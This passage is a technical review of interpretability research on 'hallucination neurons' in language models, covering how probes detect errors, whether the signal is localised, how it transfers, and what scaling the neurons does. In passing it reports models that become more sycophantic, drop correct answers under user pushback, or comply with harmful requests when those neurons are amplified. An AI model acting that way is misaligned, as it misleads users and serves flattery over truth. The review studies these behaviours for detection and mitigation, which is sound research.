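They applied the probes trained on the six instruction-tuned models to the corresponding base models without retraining. Base models tend to continue a question instead of answering it, so the researchers added "Answer:" after each question and cut the output off at the end of the line. Instruction tuning can shift the general level of activity and make the old threshold useless, so they measured AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. All six probes scored above 0.5 on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ, and those for the two Mistral models exceeded 0.86 on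 TriviaQA.

The probe transfers well enough to show that base models already contain the signal before instruction tuning. But the experiment compares the probe's accuracy with guessing, not with random neurons. Random neurons also did better than guessing in the tuned models, and they might transfer to the base models too. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that H-Neurons stand out in base models as much as they do after tuning.

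Gao and colleagues also measured how far instruction tuning had changed each neuron's weights. For each neuron's row in W_up and column in W_down, they computed 1 minus the cosine similarity between the base and tuned versions, which is 0 if tuning left the direction unchanged. They put the two results on a common scale, averaged them and ranked all neurons from 0 (changed most) to 1 (changed least). A random set of neurons would have an average rank of about 0.5. The H-Neurons of Mistral-Small averaged about 0.97, and those of the Gemma and Llama models averaged more than 0.58, with p < 0.001.

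This result is striking for Mistral-Small. But an average only a little above 0.58 would mean that many H-Neurons changed more than the typical neuron, even if the tendency is too consistent to be chance. The measure also leaves out W_gate, which strongly affects when a neuron is active. A neuron whose own weights stay the same can still behave differently if earlier layers change its input.

Part of the stability could come from the selection method. The L1 penalty applies only to the weight θ_j, so a neuron whose score varies a lot needs less weight to have the same effect. Unless one rescales the scores first, the probe will tend to choose neurons with large contributions, which often have long columns. A training update of a given size turns a long column less than a short one. Adding a vector of length 0.1 at right angles to a column of length 1 changes the measure above by about 0.005,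 compared with about 0.001 for a column of length 2. Comparing H-Neurons with other neurons of similar size would show whether they are unusually stable.

From these results, Gao and colleagues conclude that hallucination originates in pre-training. They suggest that predicting the next token rewards fluent text whether or not it is true, so models learn to guess. This may be right, but the experiments don't test it, because all six base models learned by next-token prediction. The experiments also don't show when in pre-training the neurons acquired their role, which would require saved copies of a model from different stages. A more modest explanation also fits the results. A base model trained on far more text about some subjects than others may well represent how familiar a subject is, and familiarity would predict errors even if it didn't help cause them.

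### Choosing neurons at the start and end of an answer

Gao and colleagues measured neurons while the model processed the answer tokens. By then it had already generated at least the first of them, so H-Neurons might be reacting to the answer as well as helping to produce it. *Detecting Hallucination in Large Language Models Through Deep Internal Representation Analysis* (Luan Zhang, Dandan Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector, MHAD, that uses two other moments: the first generation step, when the model has processed the question but generated nothing, and the last, when it generates the token that ends the response.

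They trained a separate probe on each layer at both moments. Within a layer, they ranked the probe's weights by size and kept the largest until their squares made up a set share of the sum of all the squares. For example, if the weights are 3, 2 and 1, their squares are 9, 4 and 1, and the first two make up 13/14, or 93%, of the total. They also kept only the layers whose probes performed best on validation data. They then combined the remaining values from both moments into one vector and trained a small neural network to predict hallucination from it.

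MHAD selects coordinates of a layer's output, after the down-projection, rather than neurons in the sense used for H-Neurons. Coordinate k of a feed-forward layer's output is a_1 d_1,k + a_2 d_2,k + …, a sum over every neuron in the layer, so selecting it doesn't identify any particular neuron. Luan Zhang and colleagues also built versions of MHAD that use the output of the attention layer or of the whole block.

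Five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters answered questions from TriviaQA and NQ, excluding questions whose answers change over time. The models used greedy decoding, so no errors came from random sampling. A response counted as a hallucination if it didn't contain the reference answer, so an honest "I don't know" counted as one too.

MHAD had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.80 in every model and version. A detector based on the average probability of the tokens in the response scored between 0.59 and 0.70, and GPT-4, asked to judge the responses, scored between 0.67 and 0.79. The activations evidently hold information about errors that average token probability, a simple measure of the model's confidence, misses. Gao and colleagues' detection results do not include a comparison with token probability.

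Selecting coordinates added little. In the attention version, a detector that used a single layer at the last step already scored between 0.71 and 0.77. Using selected coordinates from several layers instead changed the score by −0.003 to +0.033, and some of that gain may come from the extra layers rather than the selection. Adding the first step raised the score in four models by at most about 0.015 and lowered it in the fifth. The attention version also did better than the feed-forward version in four of the five models, though usually by a small margin, so information about errors is not limited to feed-forward layers.

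MHAD worked much less well when misleading prompts caused the errors. Luan Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write misleading information about each test question and added it to the prompt, which raised the share of hallucinated responses in all five models, to between 59% and 73%. MHAD's best AUROC in any model was 0.66, and in LLaMA3-Instruction-8B all three versions of MHAD scored below 0.5. Several of the scores are close to guessing, though Luan Zhang and colleagues describe the performance as robust because MHAD still did better than detectors based on token probabilities. A detector that had learned to recognise questions the model can't answer would fail in much this way, because a misleading prompt produces errors even on questions the model could otherwise answer. A detector that had learned to recognise false answers themselves should have done better.

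## Whether the signal belongs to particular neurons

If a probe can predict errors from about 35 neurons, it has detected information about errors in those neurons. Localisation is the stronger claim that only these neurons carry the signal. If that were true, a probe trained on fresh responses should select the same neurons again, and neurons outside the set should predict errors much less well. Three studies from 2026 tested this, and their results support detection far better than localisation.

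### Why an L1 probe keeps one of two similar neurons

Suppose two neurons have nearly the same score on every response, and the probe predicts best when their weights add up to 2. How it divides the 2 between them hardly affects its predictions, but it can affect the penalty:

| Weights | L1 penalty (sum of sizes) | L2 penalty (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
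| 0 and 2 | 2 | 4 |

The L1 penalty, which Gao and colleagues used to select H-Neurons, is the same however a given total weight is split between neurons 1 and 2, so tiny differences in the data decide the split. If neuron 1 fits the training responses slightly better, shifting weight to it improves the predictions without increasing the penalty, and neuron 2 can end up with a weight of exactly zero. On another sample of responses from the same model, neuron 2 might fit slightly better and neuron 1 would drop out. An L2 penalty favours an even split, so it tends to keep both.

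Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved a version of this for linear regression with an L1 penalty, known as the lasso. In their setup, two observed variables are copies of one hidden variable with a little independent noise, and a third variable carries a weaker signal of its own. With high probability the lasso first selects one of the copies, each being equally likely, and then the weaker variable before the other copy. (H-Neurons come from logistic regression, which the proof doesn't cover, but the penalty is the same.)

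Counting how often a neuron is selected over many samples doesn't solve the problem. Faletto and Bien simulated data with ten close copies of an important hidden variable. Each copy was a better predictor than the other observed variables, but the lasso's selections were divided among the copies, so it selected each of them less often than many weaker variables. A neuron that is selected in only a tenth of samples could therefore be one of ten equally good ones.

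Researchers often compare two selections by their Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Suppose there are ten signals, each carried by two interchangeable neurons. Two probes that each keep one neuron per signal would detect errors equally well, but they would share about five of the 15 neurons selected between them, a Jaccard similarity of 0.33.

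### H-Neurons on a second attempt

Cavus and colleagues repeated the search for H-Neurons in Gemma-3-4B and in MedGemma-4B, a medical model from the same family. Like Gao and colleagues, they used ten sampled answers to filter questions, but they trained a separate probe on each dataset. In Gemma, the probes used four to nine neurons and had AUROCs of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. The MedGemma scores were lower, at 0.735, 0.955 and 0.612.

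Detection therefore replicates, though the scores are not reliable to three decimal places. A second run on NQ-Open in Gemma gave 0.702. Cavus and colleagues also counted refusals as incorrect answers, so a question the model declined ten times went into the hallucinated group. Refusals are probably easy to recognise from activations, so having many of them in a dataset would inflate its score.

Cavus and colleagues compare two different quantities when they say that their gaps on TriviaQA and BioASQ exceed the original ones. Their TriviaQA gap of 0.311 is the AUROC minus 0.5. The original gap of 0.149 is the accuracy of H-Neurons minus that of random neurons. The original figures exactly match Gao and colleagues' results for Gemma-3-4B, although Cavus and colleagues attribute them to a different model family.

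Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on true answers and the accuracy on false ones, allows a fairer comparison, because it equals ordinary accuracy on Gao and colleagues' evenly split test sets. For probes trained on TriviaQA in Gemma-3-4B, the results are:

| Test questions | Gao and colleagues | Cavus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.9% | 71.2% |
| NQ-Open | 70.7% | 65.3% |
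| BioASQ | 71.0% | 78.1% |

The two studies labelled their test answers differently, so small differences between their results mean little. The replication looks about as strong as the original.

Cavus and colleagues then examined which neurons the Gemma probes had selected. They looked for unselected neurons with closely correlated scores, retrained the probe on five resampled training sets, and compared its selection with the top neurons of an L2 probe. (The TriviaQA row comes from a separate run that selected ten neurons.)

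| Dataset | Neurons selected | With an unselected partner correlated above 0.7 | Jaccard similarity between resamples | Also among the top L2 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

Two sets of equal size share about 62% of their neurons at a Jaccard similarity of 0.45, and about 82% at 0.69. So the selection isn't random, but much of it changes with the sample. The disagreement with the L2 probe is also consistent with a redundant signal. If a hundred neurons share a signal, an L2 probe gives each a small weight, and all of them may rank below a single neuron with a weaker signal of its own.

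The correlations are harder to interpret. A correlation of 0.7 means that two neurons share about half their variance, and the shared half need not be the part that predicts errors. The contribution score itself may also produce some of the correlation, because all the scores in a layer tend to rise when the layer's total output shrinks. Cavus and colleagues don't report how many randomly chosen neurons have a partner this strongly correlated, or how well the partners predict errors. Removing the selected neurons and training a new probe on the rest would test redundancy more directly. If the AUROC barely fell, the remaining neurons would have to carry much the same information.

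The TriviaQA and BioASQ selections shared four neurons, and the TriviaQA and NQ-Open selections shared one. BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none, so no neuron appeared in all three selections. Four shared neurons is far more than expected by chance, since random sets of ten and eight neurons from 348,160 would almost never share even one. The Jaccard similarity between the TriviaQA and BioASQ selections is 0.286, while even resampled versions of TriviaQA reach only 0.47.

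Neuron 4146 in layer 16 of 34 was selected in Gemma on both TriviaQA and BioASQ and in MedGemma on BioASQ, which makes it a reasonable candidate for closer study. However, Cavus and colleagues warn that even recurring neurons may only represent larger groups of neurons that behave alike.

### Random neurons in medical models

Redundancy would also explain why randomly chosen neurons detect errors as well as they do. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) measured how error detection depends on the number of neurons. They gave three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B about 21,000 questions from four medical datasets. For each model, they took the layer where a probe detected errors best and ranked its neurons by how well each one alone separated right from wrong answers.

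The top-ranked neurons outperformed random neurons from the same layer mainly in sets of fewer than about 50. At around 300 neurons, or 2–3% of the layer, the difference had almost disappeared. In Llama-3.1-8B, 500 random neurons gave an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.863 for the best selected set. Using the whole layer gave a lower AUROC of 0.815, perhaps because a probe with thousands of weights overfits more easily.

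A simple model produces the same pattern. Suppose every neuron's activation is a shared signal plus independent noise of its own, and the noise has nine times the variance of the shared signal. If the shared signal alone would give an AUROC of 0.80, and everything is normally distributed, averaging random neurons gives:

| Random neurons averaged | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.78 |
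| 300 | 0.80 |

Choosing the least noisy neurons helps when the set is small. In a large set the noise averages out, and no selection can do better than the shared signal.

This partly reconciles the result with that of Gao and colleagues, whose H-Neurons clearly beat random ones. Most of their sets were small, with about nine neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. But in Mistral-7B, H-Neurons beat about 160 random neurons by 17 percentage points on TriviaQA, a larger difference than set size alone would suggest. The results may also differ because Vankadaru and colleagues took their random neurons from a layer they had already chosen for its good detection.

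There is also a problem with their headline scores, which pool four datasets with very different error rates. BioMistral-7B was wrong on 61% of questions from MedMCQA, a collection of medical entrance exam questions, but on under 5% of those from the artificial part of PubMedQA, which asks about research papers. A probe could therefore get a good score just by recognising the dataset. The published counts are enough to calculate the AUROC of a detector that knows only which dataset a question came from and ranks answers by that dataset's error rate:

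| Model | Dataset alone | 500 random neurons | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

In Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, almost all of the score could come from recognising the dataset, and a few hundred random neurons are presumably enough for that. The evidence that the error signal itself is widely distributed comes mostly from Llama-3.1-8B and, to a lesser extent, BioMistral.

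Vankadaru and colleagues also trained an L1 probe and used the number of neurons it kept to estimate how many are needed for detection. It kept 3,046 in a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Gao and colleagues' probe kept about nine in the entire model. The number kept depends heavily on the L1 penalty, and 3,046 can't be the number needed in this layer, because 500 random neurons worked equally well.

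Which neurons ranked best also depended on how the researchers measured them and at which token position. They compared the contribution score with the gate value, SiLU(g_i · x), which is used for the neuron count in *SPD-Faith Bench*. Probes based on the two measures had almost the same AUROC, but their lists of the top 50 neurons in a layer shared only one to four neurons. On average, lists from different token positions shared at most about three neurons.

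To see whether the overall pattern persisted when the neurons changed, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA). In its usual linear form, one first subtracts each neuron's average activation, then makes a table K of the dot products between every pair of responses, using one set of neurons. A table L does the same for the other set. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / (√Σ K_ij² × √Σ L_ij²)

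Centered kernel alignment (CKA) equals 1 if two sets of neurons group the responses in the same way, even if they have no neurons in common. The CKA of the top 500 neurons across token positions was 0.86 to 0.95, so the model's general arrangement of responses changes little between them.

It is less clear whether the error signal is equally stable. A single direction accounts for 48% to 77% of the variance in these activations, depending on the model, and CKA gives most weight to dominant directions. If this direction mainly separates exam questions from questions about research papers, CKA would be high even if the error signal changed. CKA between random sets of neurons would be a useful comparison, but Vankadaru and colleagues don't report it.

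### Transfer to other subjects

A signal spread over many neurons could still be the same across tasks. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi tested this with five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and six kinds of task: general knowledge, law, financial sentiment, science, moral judgement and finding vulnerabilities in code. They trained an L1 probe on each task and tested it on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the task used for training and 0.563 on the others. The probes trained on code averaged only 0.585 on code, but leaving code out widens the gap, to 0.82 against 0.59.

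Probes transferred between datasets much better in the two studies of H-Neurons. Gao and colleagues' probe for Gemma-3-4B lost only about six percentage points of accuracy when moved from TriviaQA to biomedical questions. In the replication by Cavus and colleagues, a TriviaQA probe had an AUROC of 0.868 on BioASQ, higher than on TriviaQA. The six transfers between their three datasets had an average AUROC of 0.73, though the BioASQ probe scored only 0.626 on TriviaQA and 0.646 on NQ-Open.

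Distance between subjects may not be the explanation, since trivia and biomedicine are also far apart. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, isolated the effect of subject within medicine. Their probes read the residual stream, not individual neurons, while a model judged whether a given answer was correct. Testing the probes on medical specialties absent from the training data lowered AUROC by only about 0.03, while testing them on another collection of exam questions lowered it by 0.12 or 0.21, depending on the collection.

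Differences in labelling probably matter more, because of what counts as an error. Vaddi and Vaddi label every wrong answer a hallucination, including a misjudged sentiment or an overlooked flaw in code. TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ all mainly test whether the model can recall a fact. A probe that had learned to recognise unfamiliar names would work on all three and be of little use for judging the sentiment of a sentence about company profits. (Vaddi and Vaddi also didn't restrict their data to answers that were consistently right or wrong, but noisy labels alone would lower scores within a task as well.)

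Answer format may also affect transfer. Transfer was best between law and science, at 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other, and these were the only multiple-choice tasks of the six. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both involve structured reasoning. A simpler possibility is that the model's activations are similar whenever it picks a letter from a list.

The medical data of Vankadaru and colleagues allow a rough check, because the subject stays the same while the format changes. MedMCQA and MedQA consist of multiple-choice exam questions, and the two PubMedQA sets ask questions about research papers with the answers yes, no or maybe. Averaging their published transfer scores gives:

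| Model | Same dataset | Other dataset, same format | Other format |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

Transfer is worse between formats in every model, even though all the questions are medical. The PubMedQA sets also share a source, so more than the format changes. In Mishra and colleagues' experiments, AUROC fell between collections even though every prompt asked for a yes or no. They rewrote questions from one collection in the style of the other and found that style did not account for the fall. Other features of a dataset, such as how its authors wrote the wrong options, could also matter.

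Format could also explain why some probes do much worse than guessing. In Nemotron-4B, a probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgements, too low to be chance even with only 66 test answers. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that neurons which predict errors in one domain predict correct answers in another. But both tasks have only two possible answers, and a probe that only recognised "yes" could produce such a result. Suppose the model says "yes" in 80% of its wrong answers about code and 40% of its right ones. Treating "yes" as a sign of error gives an AUROC of 0.70. If the model says "yes" in 20% of its wrong moral judgements and 60% of its right ones, the same rule gives 0.30. Testing the probe separately on "yes" and "no" answers would show whether this happened.

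Poor transfer also doesn't show that different neurons are involved. Vaddi and Vaddi infer "domain-specific neuron populations", but they don't report how much the selections for different domains overlap. Even retraining on the same domain with a different random seed produced selections with an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.467. In Cavus and colleagues' results, the NQ-Open and BioASQ probes had no neurons in common, yet the NQ-Open probe had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ. Its neurons evidently carry information about BioASQ errors that the L1 probe trained on BioASQ drew from other neurons.

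A probe might also transfer badly because it relies on a cue specific to its training task instead of a weaker signal that all tasks share. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on one kind of falsehood sometimes failed on others, while a probe trained on every kind worked well on all. But a probe with thousands of inputs could achieve this by learning a separate cue for each kind. Training on several tasks and testing on one left out is more informative. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) did this with seven datasets in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* and found that performance fell substantially on every task they left out. Their probes also read the residual stream, so the same experiment on feed-forward neurons could give a different result.

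## What happens when the neurons are suppressed or amplified

A neuron's activity can predict errors without contributing to them. For example, the neuron may respond to unfamiliar subjects or to a false answer that the model has already begun to write. To find out whether a neuron makes false answers more likely, researchers have to change its activity and see whether the answers change.

### Scaling and its control

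In a scaling intervention, researchers multiply the activations of chosen neurons by a factor α while the model generates its answer. Each neuron normally adds a_i d_i to the residual stream, so for a given input x the layer's output becomes:

FFN_α(x) = FFN(x) + (α − 1) × (sum of a_i d_i over the chosen neurons)

Setting α = 0 removes the chosen neurons' output, and α = 1 leaves it unchanged. Setting α = 3 triples it, which is a change twice as large as removing it and in the opposite direction. If the neurons promote errors, the model should make fewer errors at α = 0 and more at α = 3.

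Amplifying the selected neurons by a factor of α = 3 could add errors even if those neurons have no special role, because almost any large disturbance can make a model worse. A random-neuron control applies the same factor to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. If the control adds as many errors, the effect is not specific to the selected neurons.

Random neurons are a fair control only if scaling them disturbs the model about as much as scaling the selected neurons. It may disturb the model less, because L1 probes tend to select neurons with large contributions. If the selected neurons typically write vectors of length 5 and random neurons write vectors of length 0.5, scaling the same number of random neurons is a much weaker intervention. Drawing the random neurons from the same layers helps, and matching them by contribution score would help more.

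### Compliance

Gao and colleagues scaled the H-Neurons in their six models by factors from 0 to 3 and reported the effect on over-compliance, not factual accuracy. They define over-compliance as a tendency to satisfy a request even at the expense of truthfulness, safety or integrity. On this view, a model that invents an answer instead of admitting ignorance is over-complying, because the user expects an answer. If that is right, neurons that predict hallucination should also affect other forms of over-compliance.

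They ran four tests. In one, they asked questions with a false premise, such as that cats have feathers, and GPT-4o judged whether the model corrected the premise. In another, they gave the model a passage of made-up facts and counted how often it chose the answer the passage supported. They also challenged the model's answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and counted how often it replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one. The last test used harmful requests. In all four tests, compliance generally rose as the factor increased.

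The rate rose by an average of about 3.03 percentage points per unit of the factor in the three smaller models and 2.40 in the three larger ones, or about 9 and 7 points over the whole range. Gao and colleagues suggest that larger models are more robust. However, the probes had also selected a larger share of neurons in the smaller models (an average of 0.16 per thousand, compared with 0.07 in the larger ones), so the intervention may have been stronger there.

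Compliance did not always rise steadily with the scaling factor. Some models became less compliant at intermediate factors on the false-premise and harmful-request tests. Gemma-3-4B gave in to pushback more often at first, then less often as the factor increased further. Gao and colleagues suspect that these dips occur because strong amplification pushes the model's internal features outside their normal range. This is plausible, but the same disturbance could also explain the rises. A model with disturbed activations might miss a false premise because it has become worse at reading questions. Amplifying random neurons would help to rule this out, but Gao and colleagues report a random-neuron comparison only for detection, not for the compliance tests.

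*We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, an undated personal blog post by Nguyen, adds the missing control for Gemma-3-4B by also scaling random neurons. Amplifying 38 H-Neurons raised compliance with misleading passages by 6.3 percentage points, while scaling random neurons left it flat. The post is not peer reviewed, but it is the most direct evidence that the effect on compliance is specific to H-Neurons. On 86% of questions, the result was the same at every scaling factor, so the neurons may mainly affect decisions that were already close.

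Nguyen also found a scoring error. At high factors, the model began to write out the text of its chosen option instead of the letter. The scoring program counted this as non-compliance, so the model seemed to resist the misleading passages. Nguyen then matched the text to the options and found that compliance had risen. This error probably doesn't explain the dips that Gao and colleagues describe, because those came from other tests, mostly ones judged by GPT-4o.

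The link between compliance and hallucination is harder to establish. In the misleading-passage test, the compliance rate is the benchmark's own accuracy score, because the benchmark counts answers that follow the passage as correct. Such an answer is false, but the input supports it, so it would be faithful under the definition Huang and colleagues use in *ParamMute*. If amplifying H-Neurons makes a model follow these passages more often, hallucinations increase when defined as false statements but decrease when defined as statements the input doesn't support.

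### Factual accuracy

Cavus and colleagues measured accuracy directly. They suppressed or doubled the activations of nine neurons in Gemma-3-4B and seven in MedGemma-4B, and compared the results with those for random neurons from the same layers. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Model and questions | No change | Suppressed | Doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
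| MedGemma-4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

Suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy in both models, although it should have raised accuracy if those neurons caused errors. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points, while suppressing random neurons lowered it by 1.4. On BioASQ, it fell by 0.9 points, while suppressing random neurons raised it by 1.8. Cavus and colleagues conclude that suppression has a causal effect that random neurons do not reproduce, but differences this small could easily come from disturbing a handful of arbitrary neurons.

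Cavus and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare suppression with no intervention, and got p < 0.001 for Gemma and p = 0.026 for MedGemma. The test compares the number of answers that changed from right to wrong with the number that changed from wrong to right. They did not test suppressing these neurons against suppressing random ones.

The p-values may also be too low. Each condition used 500 questions and five random seeds. On TriviaQA, accuracy varied so little between seeds (by 0.003 or 0.004) that the five runs probably reused the same questions. If the test treated the runs as 2,500 independent questions, it overstated the evidence.

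In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi test three models on all six domains, with 200 questions per domain. Setting the selected neurons to zero changed the hallucination rate within a domain by 0.0019 (p = 0.316), a net difference of about seven answers in 3,600. Zeroing neurons selected in one domain changed the rate in the others by 0.0001. Tripling the activations changed the rate by −0.0006 within domains and −0.0042 across them, and random neurons changed it by about zero. They conclude that H-Neurons are useful for diagnosis but too few to control hallucination.

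The use of greedy decoding could hide a weak effect. Suppose an intervention raises the probability of "Canberra" from 30% to 40% and lowers that of "Sydney" from 60% to 50%. The model would still answer "Sydney", so the hallucination rate would not change. Measuring the probability of the correct answer would be more sensitive. Even so, an effect that almost never changes the answer would have little practical value.

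Vankadaru and colleagues tried to steer their four models in the single layer where detection worked best. They changed neurons chosen by contribution score, and also tried steering along two directions in activation space: the direction of greatest variation, and the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers. Changing the selected neurons shifted the output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.0002 to 0.0096. Stronger interventions didn't reliably change correctness either.

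None of the 16 comparisons (four models on four datasets) was significant after a Holm correction. Without a correction, 16 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce 0.8 false positives on average if no intervention had any effect. Holm's method requires the lowest p-value to be below 0.05/16 (about 0.003), the next below 0.05/15, and so on. These stricter thresholds make a small real effect hard to detect, especially when the model has few wrong answers to fix. Llama-3.1-8B got only 89 questions wrong in the artificial part of PubMedQA, so a 20% test set would contain about 18 of them. The confidence interval is more informative than the count of significant results because it is consistent with at most a small advantage over random neurons.

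### Invented citations

The strongest claim that suppressing neurons improves accuracy comes from *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (April 2026), a study of references that models make up. Chen, Quan and colleagues had nine models list papers on 50 computer science topics from memory, producing 108,000 references. They checked the title, authors, venue, year and DOI (a permanent identifier) against OpenAlex, a database of publications, and used a model with web search to review unclear cases. Two experts agreed with 93% of the labels in a sample of 200. The models were least accurate on author names. When asked for 15 references at a time, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got the authors right in 13.1% of them and the title in 40.2%.

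Probes trained to detect errors in one field of Qwen's references did little better than chance on the other fields, with AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.59. (In a second model, Mistral-Small-24B, they transferred noticeably better.) Chen and colleagues therefore looked for separate neurons for each field in Qwen. They took the contribution score of every neuron, averaged over the tokens of one field, such as the author names. With 64 layers of 27,648 neurons, this gave 1,769,472 scores per reference. They then trained a logistic regression to predict whether the field was wrong, with this penalty on the weights:

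λ (0.8 Σ|w_j| + 0.1 Σ w_j²)

An elastic net combines the L1 and L2 penalties, which should make the choice between similar neurons less arbitrary than with L1 alone.

To make the selection even more stable, Chen and colleagues repeated the regression on 20 random halves of the data and kept the neurons it selected in more than 60% of runs (at least 13). They then discarded those with negative weights. When they shuffled the labels and repeated the procedure, no neuron passed the threshold, so the neurons they kept are unlikely to have been selected by chance. The procedure may still have missed equally good neurons if the regression alternated between similar ones, leaving each below the threshold.

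The researchers then had Qwen generate about 100 new references for each intervention, using greedy decoding. For the random control, they set an equal number of random neurons to zero in five separate trials. Each row below gives accuracy, in percent, for the field whose neurons they changed:

| Field | Neurons | No change | Suppressed (factor 0) | Amplified (factor 4) | Random neurons removed |
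|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3 | 82.8 | 4.7 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5 | 23.7 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Year | 129 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 51 | 41.2 | 35.1 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 30 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 38.1 | 49.1 |

Chen and colleagues consider amplification the clearest evidence that these neurons cause errors, because it reduced accuracy in all five fields. But they did not amplify random neurons for comparison, and much of the fall looks like general damage to the model. Amplifying the title neurons fourfold also reduced author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%. Twofold amplification still left title accuracy at 73.2%. Amplifying the venue neurons reduced DOI accuracy about twice as much as venue accuracy.

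The DOI neurons are an exception. Amplifying them lowered DOI accuracy by 16.5 percentage points, while accuracy in the other four fields rose by between 4 and 11 points. General damage would not produce this pattern, so it is the best evidence in the study for neurons with a specific role, although it is one result from about 100 references.

Suppression had a much smaller effect. Title and author accuracy rose by just over 6 points each and DOI accuracy by 0.6, while year and venue accuracy fell by 2.0 and 6.1. The average gain was about 1 point. With about 100 references per condition, the standard error of the title and author gains is nearly 6 points, so either could be due to chance. Suppressing the year neurons improved accuracy on every field except the year. Chen and colleagues overstate these results when they say that suppression "improves performance across fields."

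Suppression looks better when compared with random removal, by an average of 8.6 points, but about 7.6 of those points come from the decline in the random control. That much harm from removing so few random neurons is surprising, since random neurons had almost no effect in Vaddi and Vaddi's experiment. A single unlucky draw can't explain it, because if one of the five trials had produced no correct titles and the other four had been normal, average title accuracy would still have been about 61%, slightly above the reported 59.9%. Chen and colleagues also give a single random result for all five fields, even though the sets range from 30 to 224 neurons. Results for each trial and set size would help show what went wrong.

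Chen and colleagues' significance tests add little, because the tests treat the five fields as five data points. With five differences, the lowest p-value a one-sided signed-rank test can give is 1/32, or 0.031, which it gives whenever all the differences have the same sign. The tests of amplification and random removal both gave p = 0.031. To compare suppression with random removal, they left out a near-tie and tested the other four fields. The lowest possible p-value was then 1/16, or 0.0625, so the test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05.

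Suppression could also raise accuracy without improving recall, by leading the model to cite different, more famous papers whose details it remembers. Giving the model a fixed list of real papers and asking who wrote each one would test whether suppression improves recall.

### Why the results differ

Suppressing a neuron can't supply a fact that the model never learned. If the model doesn't know where a footballer was born, the best outcome is that it says so. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as incorrect answers, so their accuracy scores don't reflect this improvement. Suppose a model answers 50 questions correctly and 50 incorrectly, and suppression turns ten of the incorrect answers and two of the correct ones into "I don't know". Accuracy falls from 50% to 48%, although the model makes 40 false statements instead of 50.

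This would fit the over-compliance interpretation well. It could also explain the small drop in accuracy on TriviaQA, but so could mild damage to the model. Counting correct answers, false answers and refusals separately would distinguish these two explanations. Refusals are less likely to explain the null result of Vaddi and Vaddi, since in most of their tasks the model chooses from a few fixed answers.

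The studies also changed different sorts of neurons. Gao and colleagues scaled only neurons with positive weights, whose activity is associated with false answers. Cavus and colleagues, like Vaddi and Vaddi, defined H-Neurons as those with any non-zero weight, which includes neurons associated with correct answers. If such neurons help the model answer correctly, suppressing them along with the others could cancel any benefit or lower accuracy.

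Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the neurons may be redundant because many others carry the same signal. If 100 neurons contribute equally to a tendency to hallucinate, removing one leaves 99% of the signal and tripling one raises it to 102%. Either change is unlikely to affect many answers. Redundancy can explain why both suppression and amplification failed, but it doesn't explain why similarly small sets affected compliance. Compliance may depend on fewer neurons. Researchers could test for redundancy by scaling the selected neurons together with all their close correlates and checking whether this has more effect than scaling an equally large random set.

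The studies also differ in which layers the researchers changed. Vankadaru and colleagues changed one layer, and the layer where a probe works best may be the wrong place to intervene. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) gives an example from research on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Three forms of sycophancy were easiest to tell apart at layer 18, but removing the directions that distinguished them there had little effect on the output. The effect of the same intervention peaked at layer 22 for one form and layer 26 for another, where it was about 80 times as disruptive as at layer 18. That experiment removed directions rather than neurons, but it shows that a probe can find a strong signal at a layer where the signal has little influence on the output. Vaddi and Vaddi drew their neurons from all layers and still found no effect, so the choice of a single layer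 can't explain every null result.

The number of neurons probably matters less than how much they add to the residual stream and whether other neurons can compensate. Gao and colleagues' set for Llama-3.1-8B contained about nine neurons, as many as Cavus and colleagues suppressed in Gemma. Chen and colleagues used 224 for titles, and suppressing them produced no clear gain over the unmodified model.

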